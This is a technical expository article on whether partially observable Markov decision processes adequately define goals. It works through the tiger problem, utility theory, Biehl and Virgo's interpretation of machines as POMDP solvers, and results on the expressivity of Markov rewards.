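# Are partially observable Markov decision processes an adequate way to define goals?

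## What a POMDP is, and what a utility function is

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose state it cannot see directly. The agent receives observations that give partial information about the state, and each action brings a numerical reward that depends on the actual state. The agent's goal is to maximize its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. The model developed in operations research, with work by Karl Åström in 1965 and Edward Sondik in 1971, and AI researchers later adopted it for robots and planning. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* describes it as possibly the most general representation of planning under uncertainty for a single agent.

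POMDPs can be used not only for planning but also to define what having a goal means. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, used them to say when a physical system counts as an agent with beliefs and a goal, and noted that other formulations of a goal are possible. The best-known alternative is the utility function, which is older and more general. It assigns a number to each complete course of events, and the agent maximises the expected value of that number. A discounted sum of rewards is a narrow kind of utility function, so whether POMDPs are an adequate way to define goals depends largely on how narrow it is and on who is using it for what purpose.

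### The parts of the model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build a POMDP from six parts:

- S, a finite set of hidden states of the world;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s;
- Ω, a finite set of observations;
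- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′.

The word "Markov" means that T and R are restricted so that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If the agent can see the state directly, Ω and O are unnecessary, and the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep track of how likely each state is. That record is its belief state b, a probability distribution over S. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

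b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old belief for the effects of the action. The factor O then raises the probability of the states that would have made the observation likely and lowers that of the others, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, where only the third, the goal, looks different. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise goes west. An agent starts with equal belief in squares one, two and four. If it tries to move east and does not see the goal, it should assign those squares probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another attempt with the same result, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent has probably been bumping against the east wall.

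A correctly updated belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state of the world. The agent can therefore throw the history away and choose its actions from b alone. A rule for doing so is a policy, and the best policy maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is five steps away counts for about 5.9. Discounting keeps an infinite sum finite. It also has a second reading: the same figure is the total undiscounted reward that the agent can expect if its run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step. Biehl and Virgo remark of this discounted sum that it "specifies the goal", which is worth keeping in mind, because γ is as much a part of the goal as R is.

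To find the best policy one works backwards from the future. Let V(b) be the most that the agent can expect from belief b onwards. Then V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief that follows from b, a and o. In words, the value of a belief is the expected reward of the best action now, plus the discounted value of the belief that the agent will probably hold next. The best action is whichever one attains the maximum. Nothing in the equation marks off actions that gather information from actions that change the world. An agent looks before it acts when looking leads to beliefs of higher value, and for no other reason.

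The term Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) is the true expected reward, Kaelbling and colleagues explain, because the belief state comes from a correct model of the world. It therefore doesn't reward the agent for merely believing that things are going well, though it may seem to. This reasoning is sound as long as the model is correct. Without a guarantee of that, the equation describes an agent that does what is best according to its own model, which others may judge to be bad.

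### The tiger problem

The standard small example comes from the same paper. An agent stands before two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger placed at random. The problem has two hidden states (tiger left, tiger right), three actions and two observations.

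Before the agent hears anything, each door is safe with probability 0.5, so opening either one has an expected value of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one report that the tiger is on the left, the agent assigns that a probability of 0.85, and opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second report of the tiger on the left raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the right-hand door is then worth opening.

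| Reports heard, all on one side | Belief that the opposite door is safe | Value of opening it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| one | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| two | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| three | 0.995 | 9.4 |

Two conflicting reports cancel, returning the agent to even odds. If only one step remains, opening a door is better than listening, which has a reward of −1, once the agent's belief that the tiger is behind the other door exceeds 0.90. With two steps left, the best plan is to listen first, because opening a door would reset the tiger's position and leave the agent knowing nothing about it on the last step. In the discounted problem with no final step, the best plan starting from even odds is to listen until one side has two more reports than the other, then open the opposite door. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five.

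An agent can carry out that plan without computing probabilities. A device that counts the reports for each side and opens a door once one side leads by two acts exactly as an agent doing the Bayesian calculation would, though it contains nothing that looks like a belief. In the formal statement of the problem, the observation after a door is opened is pure chance, so the agent never learns from its observations whether it met the tiger. The reward is a score attached to the hidden state, and a POMDP does not require that the agent observe it.

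The best plan depends on the whole specification, including parts that look like bookkeeping, such as discounting and whether the problem repeats. If the run ended at the first open door and there were no discounting, waiting for a lead of two would yield about 4.0 after the cost of listening, and waiting for a lead of three would yield about 5.2. In the repeated problem, a lead of two is better because time spent listening also postpones the next prize.

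### Utility functions over complete trajectories

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, keeps the hidden states, observations and actions of a POMDP but defines the goal differently. A utility function u assigns a number to each trajectory τ, which is the full record of hidden states, observations and actions in a run. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected u(τ).

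The classical argument for goals of this kind is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It assumes that preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
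- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M and M at least as good as N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω),

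with the sums running over all outcomes ω. The function is unique up to a change of scale and zero point: au + b, with a greater than 0, represents the same preferences. The converse holds too, since anyone who ranks lotteries by an expected value satisfies the axioms.

The theorem does not specify what the outcomes are or which ones the agent should prefer. If the outcomes are complete trajectories, the utility function can assign value to any pattern over time. Each axiom does rule out some agents, however. Completeness, for example, rules out an agent that cannot compare two goods, which is different from being indifferent between them.

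A POMDP's objective is one member of this large family:

u(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

Three restrictions separate a POMDP's objective from utility functions in general. First, the value of a run is the sum of separate contributions from its steps. Second, the discount is fixed, so a prize loses the same fraction of its value with each step of delay. This rules out an objective on which the prize is worth 10 up to the twentieth step and nothing afterwards. Third, the reward R(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. In the tiger problem, this rules out an objective on which the first prize is worth 10 and every later one only 5, because opening the right-hand door with the tiger on the left would then have to earn different rewards depending on whether the agent had already won a prize.

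Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the exact condition under which a utility function reduces to a sum of memoryless rewards. (The hypothesis in their title is the claim that all goals amount to maximising expected cumulative reward.) To the four axioms they add a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures and put the same first step t in front of both. The axiom requires that the strength of the preference between them change by a factor γ(t) and in no other way. With all five axioms in force, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

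u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and repeated use of this equation gives the discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues let γ vary from one kind of step to another, between 0 and 1. The usual POMDP holds it constant, so its objectives are narrower again. Their steps consist of what the agent observes and does, where a POMDP's reward also reads the hidden state. They cover that case by giving the designer a separate stream of observations, which may include things that the agent does not see.

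Additivity is the least limiting of the three restrictions. For any utility function on finite histories, we can define the reward of a step as the change in utility it brings, r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But each reward depends on everything that went before, so the main difference between utility functions and POMDP rewards is memory. A familiar fix is state augmentation, which adds to the state a record of the past events the goal refers to. In the example of the shrinking prize, one extra bit for "has already won once" is enough, and the two hidden states become four. Some goals need a much longer record. Ten steps of the tiger problem allow 6¹⁰ different histories of actions and observations, about 60 million, and a utility function may give each its own number, whereas the reward function of the original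 problem is a table with six entries.

The discounted sum is related to the everyday idea of a goal. Classical AI planning programs aimed to reach one of a set of goal states, and Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this aim can be written as a reward function when the state is visible or the run has a fixed length. Discounted rewards can also be translated into a goal, if γ is taken to set the chance that the run stops at each step. All rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the run ends at each step with a small probability. A share of that probability, proportional to the reward, goes to a state called success. Maximising discounted reward is then the same as maximising the chance of ending in success.

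### Specifying a goal and attributing one

So far we have taken the states and probabilities as given and left only the objective open. A designer who wants to specify a goal is in this position, and looks for an R and a γ that make the desired behaviour optimal. An observer who wants to attribute a goal starts instead with the behaviour, and looks for an objective and a set of beliefs under which it is optimal.

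The observer has far more freedom, because in Biehl and Virgo's treatment the hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation and need not correspond to anything physical. The model that the observer ascribes to the system can be wrong about the real environment, as long as the system updates and acts consistently with it. The system never observes the rewards.

Consider a device that sits before the two doors and listens forever. It does badly under the rewards of the original tiger problem, since it receives −1 at every step and never collects a prize. An observer can nevertheless interpret it as optimal in more than one way. In one interpretation, the device wants the prize but believes the reports are uninformative. Its belief about where the tiger is then stays at one half, so opening either door has an expected reward of −45, and listening at −1 is better. In another, the device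 interprets the reports correctly but has a different goal, in which the prize and listening both have a reward of 0 and only the tiger has a negative reward. It can then never do better than to leave the doors shut. Levine states the general result that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot determine both the goal and the world-model, because many pairings of the two fit it. Biehl and Virgo narrow the possibilities by also requiring that the system's internal states change as the ascribed beliefs should. This rules out the second interpretation for a device that retains nothing of what it hears, because the beliefs in that interpretation change with the reports.

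A formalism can therefore work for a designer but not for an observer, or the reverse. If the wanted behaviour depends on an event that the given states do not record, no reward function over those states will produce it, and the designer must change the states or find another formalism. This causes little difficulty for an observer, who can include the missing record among the hidden states from the start. The observer's main problem is that many different reward functions may fit the system's behaviour, in which case finding them reveals little about what the system is after. This does not matter to a designer, who can use any reward function that leads to the same best policy. So an example in which rewards over fixed states cannot express some task counts against POMDPs as a language for designers, but may not count against them as a language for observers.

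### Three demands on a formalism

"Adequate" can also mean weaker or stronger things. The weakest requirement is that the right policies are optimal under the objective. A stronger one is that the objective ranks all policies correctly. In either case, someone must be able to use the objective to find a good policy or to check whether a given system satisfies it.

The tiger problem shows that two reward functions can share a best policy but rank other policies differently. Consider two poor policies over a long run with negligible discounting. Under the original rewards, listening forever earns −1 per step, while opening a door after a single report earns −3.75. If the penalty for listening rises from 1 to 7, the best policy is still to wait for a lead of two, but the order of the two poor policies reverses. Listening forever now earns −7 per step and opening after one report earns −6.75.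 The two reward functions are therefore interchangeable for someone who cares only about the best policy, but not for someone who must choose between the two poor ones.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) chose the stronger demand when they compared 17 ways of stating objectives in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They separate the environment from the objective, and count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They chose this demand because training often stops short of the optimum, and an objective that ranks the imperfect policies correctly gives a more useful signal along the way. That reason applies to a designer who trains a system, but much less to an observer who has one system and asks whether its behavior is optimal.

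Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms and find that utility functions over trajectories can express everything that discounted Markov rewards can, and more, but are generally intractable to optimise. They conclude that none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Their environments are finite, and their agents see the state. Such environments are special cases of POMDPs, so if Markov rewards cannot express a ranking there, POMDPs over the same states cannot express it either.

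The Bellman equation works because the value of the future depends on the past only through the agent's present belief, which is not true for a utility function with memory. Even with this equation, POMDPs are hard to solve. Exact planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than those in NP. In 1998 the exact algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, although approximate methods had already given a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states. Attributing a candidate POMDP to a machine instead requires checking that the machine's states update as beliefs should and that each output is the optimal action for the belief ascribed to the machine. Biehl and Virgo claim only that this check is possible in principle, and someone must already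 have proposed the POMDP.

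## A machine that can be read as solving a POMDP

Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent covers even simple devices such as the report counter in the tiger problem. An observer proposes a POMDP and a way to translate the device's internal states into beliefs about its hidden states. If the ascribed beliefs and the device's outputs each pass a test, the device together with the POMDP counts as an agent.

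The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever doing so improves our predictions of its behavior. Biehl and Virgo test whether the meaning proposed for a system's physical states is consistent with how the system works, rather than whether it improves predictions. They assume that the observer already knows how the system works physically, which they admit is a strong assumption. Such an observer can already predict the system's behavior, so the interpretation doesn't need to improve those predictions.

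### The machine and the interpretation map

The only physical thing in the definition is a stochastic Moore machine, which has a set of internal states, a set of inputs and a set of outputs. In state m it produces the output a(m), which depends only on m. It then receives an input o and moves to a new state m′ with probability μ(m′ | o, m). The tiger counter is such a machine. Its five states, −2 to 2, track the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" ones. It listens in states −1, 0 and 1, opens the right-hand door in state 2 and opens the left-hand door in state −2. After opening either door, it returns to state 0.

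The observer adds an interpretation map ψ, which assigns each physical state m a probability distribution ψ(s | m) over the hidden states s. For the counter, ψ translates a lead of k into a probability of 0.85ᵏ / (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ) that the tiger is on the left. The device doesn't need to compute this formula. The map may also assign the same belief to several physical states, leaving out physical details that have no bearing on the beliefs.

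The interpretation map first appeared in an account without actions or goals. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) asked when a system that only receives inputs counts as drawing inferences from them. They called such a system, together with a chosen interpretation, a reasoner. One of their machines receives a stream of +1s and −1s and counts each. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin. With counts of 5 for +1 and 3 for −1, the ascribed belief is a distribution over all possible biases, with a mean probability of 0.625 for +1.

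The observer can also use only the difference between the counts, and interpret the machine as deciding between two coins, one that gives +1 with probability 3/4 and one that gives +1 with probability 1/4. A difference of 2 then means odds of 9 to 1 for the coin that favours +1, and the next input is +1 with probability 0.7. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the machine's workings settles which is right. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, could settle it.

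### The consistency equation

An observer cannot choose the map freely, because the ascribed beliefs have to keep up with the machine. Suppose that the machine is in state m, produces the output a = a(m), receives the input o and moves to m′. With the POMDP's transition probabilities T and observation probabilities O, the consistency equation requires for each hidden state s′ that

O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) ψ(s | m) = ψ(s′ | m′) · Pr(o | m)

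where Pr(o | m) is the sum of the left-hand side over all s′. The left-hand side is the probability, according to the belief at m, that the world moves to s′ and the machine receives o. The right-hand side splits the same probability into the chance of o and the belief at m′. Dividing by Pr(o | m) gives the ordinary belief update of a POMDP, with ψ(s | m) as the old belief and ψ(s′ | m′) as the new one. If the machine moves at random, the equation has to hold for every m′ that it might move to.

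A device that remembers only the last report at the tiger's doors fails this test. After a single report of "right", Bayes' rule puts the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.15, but after "left" and then "right" it is 0.5. The device is in the same physical state both times, and ψ can assign only one belief to that state, so no interpretation map makes the device consistent with the tiger problem. It is consistent with a different problem, in which the tiger moves to a random side before every report, because earlier reports then give no information about where the tiger is now.

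Randomness in the machine also limits how an observer can interpret it. Virgo and colleagues show that, for finite machines, the consistency of an interpretation depends only on which state transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If a machine can go from any state to any other on any input, it has only trivial interpretation maps, in which every state stands for the same belief.

When Pr(o | m) is zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever the belief at m′ is, so the machine may do anything after an input that its ascribed belief rules out. Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state machine. One state represents not knowing which of two hidden states is the true one, and each of the others represents being certain of one of them. The hidden state never changes, and the inputs reveal it. If the machine is in a state of certainty and receives an input that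 contradicts that certainty, the machine moves at random, and the interpretation is still consistent. They compare this with logic, where anything follows from a contradiction, and mention stricter alternatives, such as leaving the belief undefined after such an input.

### Optimal outputs and Proposition 1

A machine that meets the consistency equation has beliefs but may act to no purpose. To count as a solution to a POMDP, it must also satisfy

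a(m) = π*(ψ(m))

for every state m, where π* is the POMDP's optimal policy. The tiger counter satisfies this in the discounted problem. The condition also ties the ascribed actions to the machine's real outputs. Without it, Biehl and Virgo note, an observer may interpret even a machine with no outputs as influencing the hidden states, provided that the ascribed beliefs take the imagined influence into account.

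The optimal policy π* of a POMDP is defined on the assumption that beliefs change in the standard way, because the value of an action in the Bellman equation depends partly on the beliefs it will lead to. If the beliefs ascribed to a machine changed in some other way, choosing the same action as π* in every state would guarantee little. Proposition 1 rules this out for any machine with a consistent interpretation as a solution to a POMDP. After any input that has positive probability under the ascribed belief, the belief at the machine's new state is exactly what the standard update gives from the belief at its old state and the optimal action there.

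The proof consists of dividing the consistency equation by Pr(o | m) and replacing a(m) with π*(ψ(m)), which the optimality condition allows. This gives the standard update. V(ψ(m)), the value of the belief that m stands for, is therefore an optimal value function on the machine's own states.

The proposition assumes the machine already has such an interpretation. It does not prove that the interpretation is unique, or that the machine will do well in its actual surroundings. Such machines are easy to construct. A Moore machine solves the POMDP if its states are the beliefs themselves, it moves between them by Bayesian updating, and π* determines its outputs. The definition also covers machines whose states only represent beliefs, as the counter's five numbers do.

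### Sondik's problem

Biehl and Virgo took their worked example from a small POMDP that Sondik solved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). Hansen describes it as a marketing problem in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*. Consumers either prefer a company's brand (hidden state 1) or do not (hidden state 2). The company markets a luxury version of its product (action 1) or a standard one (action 2), and then observes a purchase (input 1) or no purchase (input 2).

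The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which ψ translates into a probability of m for hidden state 1 and 1 − m for hidden state 2. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188, and action 2 otherwise. The POMDP that Biehl and Virgo ascribe to it has these figures:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving from state 1 to state 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Chance of moving from state 2 to state 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
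| Chance of input 1 if the new state is 1 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| Chance of input 1 if the new state is 2 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| r in state 1 | 4 | 0 |
| r in state 2 | −4 | −3 |

Suppose that the machine starts at m = 0.5, and so takes action 2. The probability that the next hidden state is 1 is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for hidden state 2. Bayes' rule then gives

- after input 1: 0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648
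- after input 2: 0.45 × 0.1 / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.375 = 0.12

The machine does not go through these steps. For m from 0.1188 upwards it has one fixed formula for each input, and at m = 0.5 these give

- on input 1: 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60) = 1.8 − 1.152 = 0.648
- on input 2: −1/5 − 12/(5m − 40) = −0.2 + 0.32 = 0.12

The machine's update matches Bayes' rule for every m in this range, not only at 0.5. Bayes' rule gives (0.36 + 0.09m)/(0.6 + 0.05m) after input 1 and (0.04 + 0.01m)/(0.4 − 0.05m) after input 2, and the machine's formulas are the same two fractions written differently. Starting from 0.5, input 2 brings m down to 0.12, which is just above the switching point, so the machine takes action 2 again. A second input 2 brings m down to about 0.105, and the machine changes to action 1.

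The ascribed beliefs are therefore consistent, but the outputs are not optimal for the table of r as Biehl and Virgo print it, since they call r a reward. At m = 1 the machine takes action 2 and receives 0, but action 1 would give it 4. Action 1 makes hidden state 1 less likely at the next step, but this would lose less than 1 in later rewards if the machine took action 2 from then on.

The explanation is that *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* is about minimising discounted costs, so a lower r is better. Hansen calls the figures rewards too, though the values he computes fit only costs. He also gives 4/5 for the two probabilities that the table lists as 1/5. With costs, his probabilities and his discount factor of 0.9, the best switching point is about 0.119, as it should be. The machine's formulas below that point must change to match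 the probabilities. These slips do not affect 0.648 and 0.12, which depend only on action 2. With the corrections, the example still proves that such machines exist, as Biehl and Virgo intended.

The switching point depends on the discount factor, which Biehl and Virgo leave out of their list of the parts of a POMDP and don't specify for the example. If only the immediate cost mattered, action 1 would be better when 4m − 4(1 − m) is less than −3(1 − m), that is, when m is below 0.2. A machine that switches just below 0.2 therefore solves a problem with the same costs and a discount factor close to 0. An observer could also explain the switch at 0.119 by a discount factor close to 0 and somewhat different costs. The machine's states, outputs and ascribed beliefs would be the same under either explanation, but only one of the two goals would be far-sighted.

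A machine can produce the right outputs and still fail the definition. Hansen's algorithm solves Sondik's problem with a controller that has only three internal states, labelled X, Y and Z here. The controller takes action 1 in X and action 2 in Y and Z. Input 1 always leads to Z. Input 2 leads from Z to Y, from Y to X, and from X back to Y. If the controller starts in Z and the corrected machine starts at 0.5, they produce the same outputs for any sequence of inputs.

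Yet the controller has no consistent interpretation with Sondik's POMDP. Repeated input 1 keeps it in Z, so the belief for Z would have to be 0.663, which input 1 leaves unchanged. Input 2 followed by input 1 also returns the controller to Z, but under Bayes' rule the belief changes from 0.663 to 0.127 and then to 0.613. The definition therefore excludes a machine that behaves perfectly, because the machine has too few states to give each of these beliefs its own. The definition is reasonable for an observer who wants to locate beliefs in the machine's physical states, but too strict for one who only wants to know what goal the behaviour serves.

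### What need not be real

The machine never observes the costs 4, −4, 0 and −3, and none of its formulas contains them. They matter to the definition only because they determine which policy is optimal, so an observer could double them all and the interpretation would still hold.

The model in the table need not match the machine's surroundings either. Suppose the machine's sensor breaks and produces inputs 1 and 2 at random. The machine still moves from 0.5 to 0.648 or 0.12, and the interpretation is as consistent as before, because the definition concerns only the machine's internal workings. The ascribed beliefs are now wrong, and the machine's actions may have bad results. The machine will never correct this, because the ascribed uncertainty is about which of the two hidden states is the true one, not about the probabilities in the table.

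Virgo and colleagues wanted to allow for this. They still want to count a system as reasoning if it reasons correctly in one environment but ends up in another where the same inferences fail. Their machine with two counts could be in a world where +1 and −1 strictly alternate. An observer can interpret it as treating these inputs as independent coin tosses and growing ever more certain that the coin is fair. It can't detect the alternation because the counts don't record the order.

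The consumers and the brand also need not exist. The observer still can't interpret a machine however they like, because the device with a memory of one report shows that a machine can fail to fit a given interpretation. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes an interpretation as a stance that an observer may choose to take, but treats the patterns in the system's dynamics that make the stance possible as real.

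### Why POMDPs, and at what price

Biehl and Virgo chose POMDPs because they have hidden states for the beliefs to be about, a goal, and a definition of acting optimally towards it. POMDPs are also convenient because the optimal policy is a function of the belief state, which makes a solved POMDP very nearly a Moore machine. If the utility function had memory, the machine's states would have to represent more than beliefs about the present hidden state.

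They assume a Moore machine with deterministic outputs, exact Bayesian updating, discounted rewards over an infinite horizon and optimal action. They do not claim that systems such as living organisms meet these conditions, and say they adopted these assumptions "only because they make it possible to be relatively precise". They also leave aside how to draw the boundary around a system and how the system came to be.

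Some of the commitments are strict. If the formula for input 1 took the machine from 0.5 to 0.65 instead of 0.648, the beliefs would no longer be consistent with Sondik's POMDP. Biehl and Virgo regard Moore machines as general enough to represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents, but a computer that stores m to a limited number of decimal places makes errors of this kind. The machine's actions must also be exactly optimal. A machine that switches at 0.15 does not solve the problem with Sondik's costs and a discount factor of 0.9, however little it loses by switching there. An observer who wants to call it an agent has to find another POMDP for which switching at 0.15 is optimal, and so has to describe a small mistake as a different goal or a different model of the world.

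The other commitments are easier to relax. Biehl and Virgo made the outputs deterministic for simplicity and say that other choices may suit other cases. They also mention a finite horizon as an alternative to discounting. They expect each commitment to have alternatives that lead to other notions of an agent, and they do not argue that every agent is rational or has beliefs and goals. They therefore present POMDPs as one workable way to define a goal, without arguing that every goal can be defined this way.

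### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, also called active inference, likewise treats a system's internal states as standing for beliefs about the outside world. But it derives the ascribed model from an assumption that the system and its environment together have a stationary distribution, meaning that the probabilities of their joint states stay the same over time. Virgo and colleagues explain that the beliefs follow from this distribution by pairing the average internal state with the average external state for each sensory state. This pairing, the synchronisation map, takes an internal state to an external one, and the ascribed belief is a bell-shaped distribution centred on that external state.

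If an observer derives a model from the actual environment in this way, the model cannot be wrong about that environment. With the broken sensor, the average external state is the same whichever input arrives, so a synchronisation map would take every internal state to the same external state. Biehl and Virgo's observer can still ascribe the beliefs 0.648 and 0.12 to the machine, as beliefs that used to be reliable but no longer are.

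The free energy principle is broader in other ways, since it covers approximate inference and continuous time. Virgo and colleagues did not know whether the beliefs it describes obey their own consistency equation. They suggest that the best model to ascribe to a system may be the one closest to the true environment.

Biehl and Virgo treat a model taken from the true environment as a special case of their definition. An observer restricted to such a model can no longer explain odd behaviour by odd beliefs about how the world works, which removes much of the freedom in attributing a goal. But the observer can still choose the rewards. Even with every probability in Sondik's problem fixed, different pairs of costs and discount factors lead to a switch at 0.119.

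## The goal of always doing the same thing, and the reward hypothesis

A designer who cannot choose the states may find that no Markov reward expresses even a simple goal. Suppose a clerk fills in one form each day, alternating between two forms, and can write the date day first (D) or month first (M). Either order is fine as long as both forms use the same one. The environment has two states, form 1 and form 2, and the clerk's choice doesn't affect which form comes next. If the choice depends only on the form, there are four possible policies, DD, MM, DM and MD, where the first letter gives the order on form 1 and the second the order on form 2. The designer needs a reward that makes DD and MM optimal and the other two not.

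Suppose form 1 comes first. Its discounted weight over the whole run is w₁ = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and that of form 2 is w₂ = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … These weights are the same under every policy. For any reward function R, the two consistent policies are worth

V(DD) = w₁R(1, D) + w₂R(2, D) and V(MM) = w₁R(1, M) + w₂R(2, M),

and the two mixed ones are worth

V(DM) = w₁R(1, D) + w₂R(2, M) and V(MD) = w₁R(1, M) + w₂R(2, D).

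Both pairs contain the same four terms, so V(DD) + V(MM) = V(DM) + V(MD). Suppose that DD and MM are both optimal, with value V*. The values of the mixed policies, DM and MD, then add up to 2V*. Neither value can exceed V*, so both equal V* and the mixed policies are optimal too. The equation also rules out the weaker demand that DD and MM both be better than the mixed policies but not necessarily equally good, because V(DD) + V(MM) would then be larger than V(DM) + V(MD).

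### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the same example with the actions relabelled in one state, so that the acceptable policies are the mixed ones. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises discounted reward. Alice can state her task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies;
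- as a partial order on policies, which may put some above others and leave the rest uncompared;
- as a partial order on trajectories of a fixed length, for example to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or else a subgoal in under twenty.

A reward function realises a task if the policies' values from the starting state, or the trajectories' discounted returns, meet Alice's requirements. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three ways of stating tasks allows some tasks that no Markov reward function realises. The clerk's goal is an example for all three, because the returns of the four possible two-day trajectories satisfy the same equation as the values of the policies. Letting Alice also choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help. A larger example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

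Alice can express some tasks with rewards only if she doesn't require all acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose every policy except MM is acceptable. Any reward that makes DD, DM and MD equally good makes MM just as good. But a reward of 1 for each D and 0 for each M makes MM worse than the other three, though those three are not all equally good. Abel and colleagues count this as a looser way of realising a set of acceptable policies.

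In their other counterexample, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one solely in a state that neither policy ever reaches. No reward can separate the two, since they produce the same behaviour. A utility function over complete trajectories cannot separate them either, so the problem is not specific to Markov rewards. A designer who cares what a system would do in an emergency that never arises would need to judge policies by something other than their outcomes.

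### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it first computes how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies, which are w₁ and w₂ in the clerk's case. The algorithm then lists the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Finally, it solves a linear program to find rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than every fringe policy by the largest possible margin ε. If this ε is above zero, the rewards realise the task.

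The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies beyond the fringe because repeatedly improving a policy, one state at a time, eventually produces an optimal one. A series of such changes that turns an unacceptable policy into an acceptable one must pass through the fringe, so the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy. In the clerk's case, the fringe is DM and MD, and the constraints are V(DM) + ε ≤ V(DD) and V(MD) + ε ≤ V(MM). Adding them and using the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm correctly reports that no reward exists.

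The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task, but the task may be a very long list. A grid of 100 cells with four moves has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, too many for a designer to go through and mark the acceptable ones. If the rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard for orders on policies.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings. Most of the environments had four states and three actions, with a discount factor of 0.95 and two acceptable policies in each set. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that expressed them. More sets were expressible under the looser standard, and fewer were when the acceptable policies differed more. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they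 chose.

Counting policies explains the effect of that difference. If every policy reaches every state, the optimal policies are always all the combinations of the actions allowed in each state. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal, and no reward function can do this for any other set of policies. A pair of policies can therefore be the full optimal set only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, and only 8 of the other 80 differ from a given policy in just one state, so a randomly drawn pair has a one in ten chance of qualifying.

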